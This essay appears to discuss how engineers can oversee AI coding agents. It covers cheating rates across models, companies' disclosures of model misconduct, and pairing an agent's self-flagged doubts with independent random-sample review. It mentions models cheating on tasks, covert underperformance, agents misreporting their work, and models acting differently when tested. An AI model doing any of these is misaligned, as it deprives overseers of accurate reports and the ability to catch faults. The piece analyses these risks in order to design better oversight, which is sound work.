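If these models cheated as often in ordinary work, an engineer who gave an agent 20 tasks a week would encounter cheating about once every six weeks with the best model and 12 or 13 times a week with the worst. Ordinary tasks may offer fewer occasions to cheat, so the ranking is probably more useful to a buyer than the rates. Two of Google's models are nearly 55 points apart, so results for the exact model a company uses are a better guide than the developer's name. A low rate of one kind of misconduct also doesn't rule out another, since OpenAI has the best score here but reported the covert underperformance in a closely related model.

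Most of what outsiders know about misconduct by AI models inside AI companies comes from the companies themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a procedure for disclosing such cases, described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and published six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. Anthropic followed in October with a report on unintended actions its models had taken in internal use. These disclosures make both companies look worse, which is a reason to believe them. But a company can publish only what it has noticed, so a lack of reports from a developer doesn't show that its models have behaved well.

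### Can a check depend on what it checks?

Good conduct by the AI reduces reviewers' work. Claude Code already often stops to ask questions during complex tasks. An agent that also accurately flagged which parts of its work were doubtful would save engineers time that training or rotating reviewers could not.

The objection is that a check isn't independent if it relies on the honesty of the system being checked. An auditor doesn't just ask the finance director which entries are wrong. The agent's warnings can fail in two ways. It may not detect its mistake, in which case the misunderstanding that caused the mistake also produces a confident summary. Or it may misreport what it did. The reviewer sees the same clean summary in both cases. And an agent that is nearly always honest could do more damage when it isn't, because people will have stopped checking its work.

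People who favor relying on the agent's good conduct can reply that reviewers can both use its warnings to direct most of their attention and still keep some checks that would work even if every warning were false. These checks include tests the agent didn't write, permissions it can't change, and reviews of a random sample of the work it presented as sound.

An invented example shows what the sample adds. An agent makes 1,000 changes, of which 50 are faulty. It marks 100 as doubtful, including 40 of the faulty ones. The engineers review those 100 and a random 90 of the other 900, for a total of 190 changes instead of 1,000. Then the vendor updates the model. In the next 1,000 changes, the agent marks only 50 as doubtful, and 20 of those are faulty.

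This could be good news if the new model makes half as many faults and still marks four fifths of them, which would leave five among the 950 unmarked changes. But it may make as many faults as before and mark only two fifths of them, which would leave thirty. The marked changes would look the same in both cases. A random tenth of each batch's unmarked changes would contain about one fault every two batches in the first case and about three per batch in the second. Engineers who catch only half of the faults they read would find half as many, but they could still tell the cases apart after a few batches.

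The company can also test the agent's candour directly by setting tasks in which some part can't be verified, such as a payment provider with no test account, and counting how often the agent reports this. The result is informative only if the model behaves the same way in a test as in real work. Under OpenAI's October Spec, GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task appears to be a test, because consistent behaviour makes safety measurements meaningful, 日本時事新聞 reports. But the company can't assume that a model follows this rule, since that is one of the things the tests are supposed to establish. Checking random samples of real work avoids this problem, as long as the agent can't know which changes somebody will read.

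When a team combines the two, a sample that turns up almost nothing for a year will look like waste, and a manager under pressure will want to cut it. By the earlier formula for when review is worthwhile, it may be worth sampling live payments for years, while the team could reasonably stop sampling variable names.

The combination works less well for the shortlist. Somebody can check whether a licence has been verified, so the hiring software's warnings about facts like this can be tested in the same way as the coding agent's. But when the software describes an applicant as risky because of a varied career, checking a sample won't uncover a hidden fault, and even a perfectly candid system will have framed the question before the manager sees it. The nearest thing to an independent check is to have a colleague read some of the applications, including rejected ones, without the scores or summaries.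 If that colleague keeps choosing people the software ranked low, the employer will have to decide what it is looking for in an applicant.
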